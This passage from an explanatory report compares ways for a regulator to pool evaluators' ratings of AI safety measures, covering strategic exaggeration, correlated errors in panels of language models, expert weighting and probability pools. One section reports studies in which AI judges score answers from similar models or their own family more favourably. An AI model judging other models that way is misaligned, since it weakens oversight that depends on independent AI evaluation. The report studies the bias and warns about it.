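Some evaluators stand to gain or lose from the regulator's decision. An employee of an AI company might rate audits low because the company would have to pay for them. A researcher who works on filtering might rate it high because a good result would attract funding. Both may be sincere, since people often choose a field because they believe in it, and company staff see the costs of a rule more clearly than outsiders do. If many evaluators have the same interest, averaging their ratings does not remove the resulting error, whether or not they are sincere.

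In the first section's table, evaluator 4 gives audits a 5. Suppose this evaluator works for an AI company and lowers the score to 0 to prevent an audit requirement:

| | Scores for audits | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Evaluator 4 exaggerates | 0, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6.0 | 7 |

The mean falls by one point, so incident reporting, at 6.8, now ranks first. The median does not change, because evaluator 4's score was already below it. If evaluator 5, whose honest score of 7 is the median, wrote 0 instead, the mean would fall to 5.6 and the median to 6.

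The median offers little protection once half of the panel shares an interest. If three of the five evaluators worked for AI companies and all gave audits a 0, the median would also be 0. The regulator should check evaluators' interests before choosing the panel. It can still ask company staff for facts about costs and feasibility without counting their scores, or publish the result with and without those scores.

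### Rules that make exaggeration pointless

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no evaluator can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such rules are very rare. Their theorem applies to rules that:

- always choose a single winner, without using chance
- allow evaluators to have any order of preference
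- allow at least three different measures to win, depending on the votes

Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one evaluator's preferences always decide the winner. Under any other rule, at least one evaluator would sometimes gain by being dishonest, though the theorem does not show that manipulation is common or easy. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballot, so replacing rankings with ratings does not avoid the problem. With only two measures, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof.

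The economist Hervé Moulin found an exception in 1980. It applies when the options lie along a line and every evaluator has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a regulator might ask how many days to give auditors to test a model before its release. If five evaluators consider 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 days ideal, the median is 30. The evaluator who wants 90 gains nothing by writing 900, because the median would still be 30. Writing a number below 30 would move the median further from 90.

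Moulin considered rules in which each evaluator reports only an ideal point. He proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof, treats evaluators equally and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must take the median of the evaluators' answers and a set of fixed points, with fewer fixed points than evaluators. With five evaluators, placing two fixed points at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the answers. Placing them elsewhere can favour longer or shorter tests without giving evaluators a reason to lie.

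Despite this result, evaluators can still manipulate the outcome when the measure with the highest median rating is chosen. An evaluator then cares about which measure wins, so Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies again. In the first section's table, where audits and incident reporting tie on the median, evaluator 5's honest ratings are 7 for audits and 8 for incident reporting. If this evaluator lowers the rating for audits to 0, the median for audits falls to 6 and incident reporting wins.

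### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI systems can rate long lists of measures quickly and cheaply, and using several models seems like an easy way to get independent opinions. Researchers have tested whether models are independent in this way on tasks with known answers, where they can measure errors directly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two collections of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so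 people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even after accounting for company and design. This makes shared mistakes harder to avoid, since a regulator would naturally choose the most accurate models for a panel.

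Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They calculated how far two models' agreement exceeded what they would expect from independent models with the same accuracy, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. They grouped 130 models by ability and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

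Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. The researchers note that these correlations do not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own model family in all four families it covers. None of these experiments tested whether models also favour safety measures that suit their developers.

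### What a panel of AI models is worth

Two studies from 2026 calculated the effective number of evaluators for panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The most common answer among 100 people was counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6.

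The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that a panel of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the models all agreed, 9% of their answers were wrong.

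Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models which of two chatbot responses was better. They compared *frontier* models, the most capable available, with smaller *open-weight* models, which anyone can download.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
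| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using models from different companies added little independence. In Kohli's study, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors with one another as three Gemini models did.

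Combining models of different ability worked better. Adding five open-weight models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, despite an effective number of 1.4. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three.

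The effective number therefore does not measure accuracy. Adding five coin tosses to the six frontier models would raise their effective number even further, from 1.9 to 5.0, because a coin's errors are independent of every other evaluator's. The open-weight models did better than coins, but they chose the right one of two responses only about 66% of the time. The effective number is most useful for comparing evaluators who are about equally accurate.

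These experiments used questions with accepted answers. Rating a proposed safety measure requires more judgement, and the models' errors on that task could be either more or less similar than in the experiments. Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to very different tasks or groups of models.

### Adding people to an AI panel

People might make different mistakes from AI models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing answers at random from the 100 annotators, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. It also favours them because the majority answer of those same annotators was treated as correct.

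Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models can achieve much greater independence. For a favourable case, suppose ten models have an error correlation of 0.5, so that together they are worth 1.8 independent evaluators. Now add one person who is as accurate as a single model and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If all eleven scores count equally, the effective number of independent evaluators rises only to 2.2. Giving the person about 35% of the total weight raises it to 2.8. Giving one person an equal vote on a large AI panel would therefore waste most of what that person contributes.

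The gain would be smaller if the person shared the models' errors. This is plausible because language models learn from human writing, and because a person who reads the models' ratings first may adopt their mistakes. The person should therefore rate the measures before seeing the models' ratings.

Barnett and colleagues used AI to evaluate policy options. Members of the public had proposed and rated measures against harms such as political manipulation. A language model then rewrote short stories about these harms as if certain measures were in force, and a model adjusted to match the public's earlier ratings scored how severe and widespread the remaining harm was. The researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves. This method can examine far more combinations than a human panel could, but its scores are not independent because they come from one model. If the model overestimates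 what transparency rules achieve, for example, it can repeat that error in every combination that includes them. Barnett and colleagues describe the scores as perceived rather than actual reductions in harm and want them to support policymakers' decisions, not replace them.

Checking the models' claims against outside evidence can catch errors that another similar model would repeat. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system for panels of fact-checking models. It estimates when several models are likely to miss the same false claim and sends those cases to be checked against sources. A regulator could similarly ask AI evaluators for the facts behind each rating and have a person check the most important ones, even when all the models agree.

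## Testing evaluators against known outcomes and weighting them by accuracy

If some evaluators judge measures better than others, their ratings should arguably count for more. The regulator can try to identify these evaluators by testing everyone on questions with known answers, since neither stated confidence nor agreement with colleagues is a reliable sign of accuracy. Such a test is useful only if people can predict, at least to some extent, which interventions will work.

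### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had academic experts and non-experts forecast the results of 15 treatments in an experiment, which used different payments and psychological incentives for people working on a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts.

The average does well because errors in opposite directions cancel:

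squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose a treatment raises output by 6%, and two experts forecast 3% and 8%. Their squared errors are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. The average of their forecasts is 5.5%, which has a squared error of 0.25. Averaging would not reduce the error if both experts made the same forecast.

Experts as a group forecast the results better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. This is discouraging for a regulator with a short list, who mainly needs the ranking. DellaVigna and Pope also found that citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy, so a regulator can't rely on CVs to find accurate evaluators. Colleagues' opinions may be no better a guide. In a few risk studies where experts rated one another, those with the best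 reputations tended to perform worse.

### Forecasts of which AI research ideas succeed

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set a task closer to AI safety. They showed 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of competing ideas, on topics such as alignment and reasoning, and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority answer was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 35% to 63%.

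Combining answers did not help here because a majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the individuals have. The majority of five independent experts is right 68% of the time if each expert is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues found one such tendency in experts, who often preferred the more mathematically complex idea even when it was ineffective.

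They also report 60.0% accuracy for the best expert on each topic, but they picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs, which averaged nine per topic. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% is no evidence that some of the experts had real skill.

Language models did better after training. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs, and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Untrained models scored around 50% or lower, but they were scored under a stricter rule than the experts were. A model had to answer correctly twice, once with the two ideas in each order, and guessing at random each time would succeed only 25% of the time.

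Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model much smaller than GPT-5 that reached 77.1% accuracy on 869 pairs of ideas, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They left out pairs with nearly equal results, so a short list of similar measures would probably be harder to judge. These studies suggest that past results contain patterns that predict success, and that experienced people don't automatically learn them.

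Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared ratings of ideas before and after someone had tried them. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one idea written by either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing who had written the ideas.

| Average effectiveness rating (1–10) | Before the idea was tried | Afterwards |
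|---|---|---|
| 19 ideas from experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| 24 ideas from a language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |

In most cases, an idea's scores before and after were weakly correlated. Noise explains part of this. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. But noise does not easily explain why the model's ideas lost almost two points while the experts' ideas stayed level. The first reviewers seem to have shared a bias in favour of the model's ideas. A regulator who asks for ratings of AI-written proposals may face the same problem.

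Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, could have provided an even closer test. The researchers had AI agents propose fixes for ten failures, such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, and measured how well each fix worked, but they did not compare the results with earlier ratings of how well the fixes would work. AI judges rated the novelty of some ideas but were told to ignore whether a method works. Each agent ranked a few candidate methods before every trial but then tried only its first choice. Chen and colleagues list forecasting whether an intervention will work as future research.

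The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, each of whom chose the failure they were most confident they could reduce. For three of the seven failures they worked on, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for damage to the model's other abilities. The researchers' confidence was a poor guide to success, although they could not revise their ideas, and an idea had to improve results on every one of several tests to score above zero.

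### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by measured performance is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. Its uses include assessing volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the calculations.

The analyst first collects test questions from the experts' field, along with answers that the experts don't know. One question might be what percentage of attacks got past a certain filter in an unpublished test. Each expert answers with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 70 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 30 and a 95% chance that it is below 70.

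The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions will fall into the intervals in about these proportions. The analyst counts the answers in each interval and calculates:

T = 2 × number of questions × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

Here s is the share of true answers that fell into an interval, p is the share the expert's probabilities imply, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is 0 when the two shares match in every interval and grows as they differ more. The *calibration score* is the p-value of T, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

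In the invented case below, evaluators J and K each answer ten questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Evaluator J | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Evaluator K | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

For J, one of the ten true answers fell outside the range from the 5% to the 95% value, which is the expected number. For K, five did, so K's ranges were too narrow. J's calibration score is about 49 times K's.

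An expert could achieve good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones with an *information score*. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, with 10% added at each end. The score for the question is:

sum of [p × ln(p ÷ r)]

where r is the share of the overall range that an interval covers. If the overall range is 0 to 100, the answer 10, 30 and 70 scores 0.29, while the narrower answer 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16. An expert's information score is the average over all questions.

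Finally, the analyst sets a cut-off for the calibration score. Experts below it get no weight, and everyone else gets a weight proportional to:

calibration score × information score

Suppose J's information score is 0.29 and K's is 1.16. Without a cut-off, J gets 92% of the weight and K gets 8%. The narrow ranges make up for only a small part of K's poor calibration, because information scores usually vary much less than calibration scores. With a cut-off of 0.05, K gets no weight. The analyst usually tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted combination the best score on the test questions.

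The model uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. The regulator could also use them to average ratings from 0 to 10, but the test does not measure the skill that ratings require. An evaluator can give honest, well-calibrated ranges for every measure and still have little idea which measures are better. To weight ratings, the regulator would do better to test whether evaluators can rank measures whose effects are known.

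### Performance weights compared with equal weights

The simplest alternative is to weight all experts equally, but many experts do badly on the test. In 33 professional studies completed after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. Performance weights gave the highest product of calibration and information in 26 of these studies, equal weights in three, and a third method in the other four.

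*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to earlier comparisons of this kind. Those comparisons used the same formula to set the performance weights and to score the combinations, which may favour those weights. They also used the same questions for both steps, which can make the weighted combinations look more accurate than they would be on new questions.

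*Cross-validation* deals with the second objection. The analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions, often about 80%, and scores the performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations on the rest. The analyst then repeats this with other splits and averages the results. Performance weights still beat equal weights, and their lead grew when analysts used more questions to set the weights. As the objection predicts, the performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than on the questions used to set the weights.

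Cross-validation does not answer the first objection, since the comparisons kept the same scoring formula. The held-back questions also come from the same set as the others, so weights that do well on them may still not suit the real question. Most of the data comes from people who use the classical model in their own work. The evidence therefore supports performance weights for panels with plenty of closely relevant test questions. It is much weaker for a panel with ten questions, where each split would leave only two for scoring.

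### Unstable weights

With ten questions, a single answer can change the weights greatly. If the true answer to one question had fallen into J's lowest interval instead of the next one up, J's calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24. If one true answer had fallen into K's second-lowest interval instead of the lowest, K's score would have risen from 0.014 to 0.075, above a cut-off of 0.05. Together, these two changes would reduce the ratio of the scores from 49 to about 3.

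Using a p-value as a weight makes this worse. The p-values of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts take the test, there is about a one-in-five chance that one scores at least five times as high as the other, even though they are equally good.

Williams (2020) points out in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that more questions give better estimates of each expert's performance. But related questions add less information than independent ones. Suppose all ten questions concern attacks on one company's models, and those models turn out to be unusually weak. A well-calibrated expert could then be too optimistic on all ten because of a single surprise. In simulations by Calleo, the usual calculation rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also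 estimated that sets of 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

Some of the low scores in the 33 professional studies may have the same cause. The analyst can correct for it by using the effective number of questions in the formula for T. If the effective number were six for the ten questions in the invented case, J's score would be about 0.83 and K's about 0.09, and the ratio of J's score to K's would fall from 49 to about 9.

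A simpler test has the same weakness when it is short. Suppose two evaluators predict which of two interventions worked better, and in the long run one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%. After ten questions, the worse evaluator has the higher score 24% of the time, and the two tie 17% of the time. A short test can identify an evaluator whose ranges are far too narrow, but it can't reliably separate competent evaluators from slightly better ones, so weights based on the differences in their scores mostly add noise.

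### What could serve as test questions

Test questions have to come from the relevant field, because general-knowledge questions can't identify the best technical experts. In an early study, Cooke and colleagues compared experienced teachers at a technical training institution with its students. The teachers did much better on technical questions, but not on questions outside their field.

For output filtering, the regulator could test evaluators on the results of unpublished attack tests, such as the share of harmful requests that got through. For methods that change a model's behaviour, it could base questions on trials like those by Chen and colleagues, asking evaluators to read descriptions of several fixes and predict how much each one reduced the failure. Published results are risky as test questions because evaluators may have read them and language models may have learned them in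 training. For this reason, Wen and colleagues checked their system on unpublished projects, where it was 63.6% accurate.

Audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are harder to cover. Possible questions include:

- how many reports companies will file in the first year of a new reporting rule
- what share of known faults an auditor found in a trial where the organisers had planted them
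- how much a little-known reporting or whistleblower law in another industry changed the number of violations

Questions of the first kind have no answers yet, so the regulator would have to wait for them before setting the weights. Questions of the last kind already have answers, but an evaluator's accuracy on aviation or finance may be a poor guide to their accuracy on AI. None of these questions tests judgement about rare disasters, because questions that can be answered within a year are usually about common events.

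An evaluator who predicts attack results well may know little about whistleblowers, so the regulator could set separate weights for technical and institutional measures, but each set would need its own test questions. AI evaluators can answer hundreds of test questions cheaply, so their weights would be more stable than those of human evaluators. The test questions would still have to resemble the real ones.

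### The surprisingly popular answer

Other methods are meant to identify good answers or good evaluators without known outcomes. In one of them, by Dražen Prelec and colleagues, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates surprisingly popular voting with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes. Those who know the answer is no also know others will get it wrong. Suppose 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%, so it wins despite being the minority answer.

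The method assumes that evaluators know how opinion would split under each possible answer. Suppose they all know that 40% of experts would favour audits over incident reporting if audits were better, and 20% would if they were not. They don't know which is the case, so their average prediction falls in between, perhaps at 30%. If 40% then favour audits, the actual share exceeds the prediction, which shows that audits are better. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives a proof for the case with two possible answers.

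Evaluators have no experience of how expert opinion on a new safety measure differs between these two situations, so their predictions may instead reflect who they talk to. Supporters of a fringe view who know that few people share it can make it surprisingly popular without being better informed. The method also assumes honest answers. On a panel of five, an evaluator who wants audits to win can predict 0% for audits instead of 50%, which lowers the average prediction by ten points.

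In the first section's table, two of the five evaluators (40%) rate audits above incident reporting. If the average prediction was 30%, audits are surprisingly popular. If one of those two had preferred incident reporting, the share would have been 20% and the result would have reversed. Extending the method directly to rankings would require each evaluator to predict how often every possible order will occur. Four measures can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore develops a version that asks only for partial votes and predictions.

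### Cultural consensus theory

*Cultural consensus theory* estimates how much each person knows from how often they agree with others. Anthropologists developed it in the 1980s to study the shared beliefs of a community, such as which illnesses people consider contagious. In its basic form for yes-or-no questions, each person knows an answer with a certain probability, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. For two people with competences D₁ and D₂, the model implies:

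2 × share of questions on which they agree − 1 = D₁ × D₂

With three people, the three rates of agreement are enough to find all three competences. If persons 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Person 1's competence is then:

√(0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48) = 0.9

The other two come out at 0.8 and 0.6. The analyst then gives more weight to the answers of the more competent people.

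Judging evaluators' competence by how much they agree with one another makes sense when the aim is to learn what a community believes, because the consensus is then the right answer by definition. But the whole community may be wrong about the effects of safety measures. Evaluators who share an error look competent because they agree, while someone who has correctly spotted a flaw looks ignorant. This method also assumes a single set of right answers, so it fails if the evaluators disagree because of their values.

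A short list causes another problem. In the table below, each rating of 6 or above from the first section's table counts as a "yes" on whether a measure is worth requiring.

| | Audits | Incident reporting | Output filtering | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
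| Evaluator 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Evaluators 2 and 3 agree on two of the four measures, so the estimated product of their competences is zero. Calculating evaluator 1's competence from the agreements among evaluators 1, 2 and 3 then requires dividing by zero. Evaluators 3 and 4 agree on only one measure, which gives an estimated product of −0.5, although competences can't be negative. With only four measures, chance alone can easily produce such results.

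### The Dawid-Skene method

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a related method in 1979 for combining the judgements of doctors who make different kinds of mistakes. It estimates each evaluator's error rates separately for each possible true answer, such as "useful" or "useless". It can therefore distinguish an evaluator who recognises most useful measures but also approves many useless ones from an evaluator who approves almost nothing.

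The analyst usually starts by assuming that the majority is right about each measure and calculates every evaluator's error rates on that basis. These rates show how much weight each evaluator's answer deserves, which gives a new probability that each measure is worth requiring. The analyst then recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time can outvote two who are right 60% of the time, because the odds in favour of the first evaluator's answer are:

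(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 4 to 1

The method assumes that evaluators err independently given the true answer. If three of the five evaluators have learned from the same mistaken report, they will form a majority, and the method will probably rate them as more accurate than the other two.

The table of yes-or-no answers shows what happens with only four measures. Evaluator 2 agrees with the majority on all four, so the first step estimates this evaluator's error rate as zero. After that, the other evaluators combined cannot outvote evaluator 2. The method stops there and returns the majority's answers, along with the unfounded conclusion that evaluator 2 never makes mistakes. Evaluator 2's original scores of 6, 7, 4 and 5 were unremarkable.

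The method uses 20 answers to estimate 11 quantities, which are two error rates for each evaluator and the overall share of useful measures. With five possible labels instead of two, it would have to estimate 104. A regulator could get more data by having the panel rate all 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, then use the resulting weights for the four on the short list. The estimates would be more stable but would still measure agreement with the panel, so a regulator without good test questions is usually better off with equal weights.

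## Pooling estimates of how much a measure reduces risk

Evaluators can estimate how likely a defined harm is with and without a measure, instead of rating the measure's effectiveness. The harm might be an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage before the end of 2028. The questions they answer also have to state what else to assume is in place, because an evaluator who expects companies to adopt audits voluntarily will see little benefit in requiring them.

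The wording of the second question matters too. If the regulator asks how high the risk is in a world with compulsory audits, an evaluator may reason that governments impose audits when AI has become dangerous, and so give a higher number. It is safer to ask evaluators to imagine that the regulator requires audits next month and nothing else changes.

### Four ways to pool probabilities

A *linear pool* is the weighted or unweighted average of the evaluators' probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces it to a 1961 paper and perhaps to the 18th-century mathematician Laplace.

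A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the evaluators' probabilities instead of adding them as a linear pool does. With equal weights, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, which for three evaluators is the cube root of the product of their probabilities. The results usually add up to less than 100%, so the analyst divides each by their sum. If three evaluators put the risk of harm at 20%, 1% and 2%, the geometric means are 3.42% for harm and 91.9% for no harm. Dividing 3.42% by the sum of the two gives a pooled risk of 3.59%.

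When there are only two outcomes, the same answer comes from the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For three evaluators:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

The median can also serve as a pool. For the same three evaluators it is 2%, while the linear pool gives 7.67%.

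### A case in which the pool decides the winner

Suppose these three evaluators also estimate the risk under measure X and under measure Y. All the numbers are invented.

| | Risk without either measure | Risk with X | Risk with Y | Reduction from X | Reduction from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 20% | 10% | 12% | 50% | 40% |
| Evaluator 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 90% | 20% |
| Evaluator 3 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 25% | 60% |
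| Mean | 7.67% | 3.87% | 4.53% | 50% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.59% | 1.18% | 2.03% | 67% | 43% |
| Median | 2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 25% | 60% |

The last three rows show the reduction calculated from the pooled risks. X ranks higher than Y under the mean and the geometric mean of odds, but lower under the median.

Under the mean, the result depends almost entirely on evaluator 1. The pooled reduction is a weighted average of the three evaluators' reductions, with weights proportional to the risk each one estimates without the measure. Evaluator 1 estimates the highest risk and therefore gets 20 ÷ 23, or 87%, of the weight. If this evaluator had given 12% for X and 10% for Y, the two pooled risks would swap and Y would rank above X.

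The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to ratios, so evaluator 2's tenfold reduction has a large effect. If evaluator 2 had put the risk with X at 0.01%, the reduction under the geometric mean would rise from 67% to 85%, while the reduction under the mean would stay at 50%. The median depends entirely on evaluator 3 here, although the other two both think X reduces risk by more.

The order of operations can also change which measure wins. If the analyst first calculates each evaluator's relative reduction and then takes the median, X wins by 50% to 40%. If the reductions are in percentage points instead, the median is 0.9 points for X and 1.2 for Y, so Y wins again. With the mean, the order doesn't matter for reductions in percentage points, because the average of the evaluators' reductions always equals the reduction in the average risk, which is 3.8 points for X and 3.1 for Y.

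An analyst who weights the evaluators must use the same weights for the risk with and without the measure. If evaluator 1 got all the weight for the risk without X and evaluator 2 got all the weight for the risk with X, the pooled estimate would fall from 20% to 0.1%, mostly because the two figures came from different evaluators.

### Merging outcomes, sharing evidence and saying zero

Three properties distinguish the pools. One is that the result is the same whether the analyst merges outcomes before or after pooling. Suppose evaluator P gives an 8% chance of a disaster through misuse and a 2% chance of one through malfunction, and evaluator Q gives 2% and 8%. Both evaluators put the total risk at 10%, and the linear pool also gives 10%. The logarithmic pool gives 4.1% for each kind of disaster, a total of 8.2%, but it would have given 10% if the analyst had merged the two kinds before pooling.

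The median can give much worse results. If three evaluators estimate the risk from misuse at 1%, 1% and 10%, and the risk from malfunction at 1%, 10% and 1%, both medians are 1%, which add up to a total risk of 2%. But the evaluators' own totals are 2%, 11% and 11%, with a median of 11%.

If every evaluator interprets new evidence in the same way, the regulator should also get the same answer whether the evaluators update before the analyst pools their estimates or the analyst pools first and then updates the result. Suppose two evaluators put a risk at 20% and 2%, and a test result then quadruples the odds. Their new probabilities are 50% and 7.5%, which average 28.8%. Averaging first gives 11%, and quadrupling those odds gives 33.1%. The logarithmic pool gives 22.2% in either order. For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of evaluators' estimates is also the same in either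 order.

The pools also treat zeros differently. If evaluator 2 claimed that X removes the risk completely, the linear pool would hardly change and the median would not change at all. The logarithmic pool would fall to zero whatever the other two evaluators estimated, because it multiplies the estimates, so one overconfident evaluator could make X look perfect. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool needs to decide in advance how to handle zeros, such as by replacing them with a stated minimum, and the choice of minimum will affect the result.

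No pool that combines several evaluators' probabilities has all of these properties. Dietrich and List describe a theorem from the early 1980s that applies when there are more than two outcomes. It shows that a pool must be linear if it keeps any forecast on which everyone agrees and its probability for each event depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event. The second condition is equivalent to consistency under merging, but linear pools are not consistent under updating unless they adopt one evaluator's probabilities and ignore everyone else's. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that consistency under updating leads to the logarithmic pool if the pooled value for each outcome depends only on the values the evaluators gave it.

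Some researchers doubt that these conflicts matter much. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports the criticism that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that consistency under merging can waste information. In its example, two professors give their opinions on whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and on whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor who thinks Nixon might be an extraterrestrial is a poor guide to where he lives, but pooling only the answers about residence leaves this out.

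It is better to choose a pool based on why the evaluators disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If one of them is right about the threat and each is equally likely to be that one, the risk is exactly the average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low. This argument suits a dispute over whether a certain kind of attack is possible at all. If the evaluators share a picture of the threat and differ because of errors in estimating ratios, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. Dietrich and List conclude that fairness can justify the linear pool but accuracy cannot, which seems too strong for disputes over whether an attack is possible.

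### When to push a pooled forecast further

*Extremising* means making a pooled forecast more confident than the average of the forecasts it combines. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves a probability above 50% towards 100% and one below 50% towards 0%.

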